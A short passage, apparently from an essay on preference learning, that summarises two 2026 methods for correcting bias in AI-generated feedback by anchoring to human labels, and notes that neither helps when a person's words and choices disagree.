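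Developers who train models on both human and AI judgements have a similar problem, and some now correct for it. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats human comparisons as the standard and defines the AI judge's bias as any departure from them. *DeDPO* (2026) uses a correction from causal inference to train image generators on cheap, noisy AI labels, and the results matched or exceeded those from training entirely on human labels. Both approaches assume the human labels are correct, so neither can help when Alice's words conflict with her choices.
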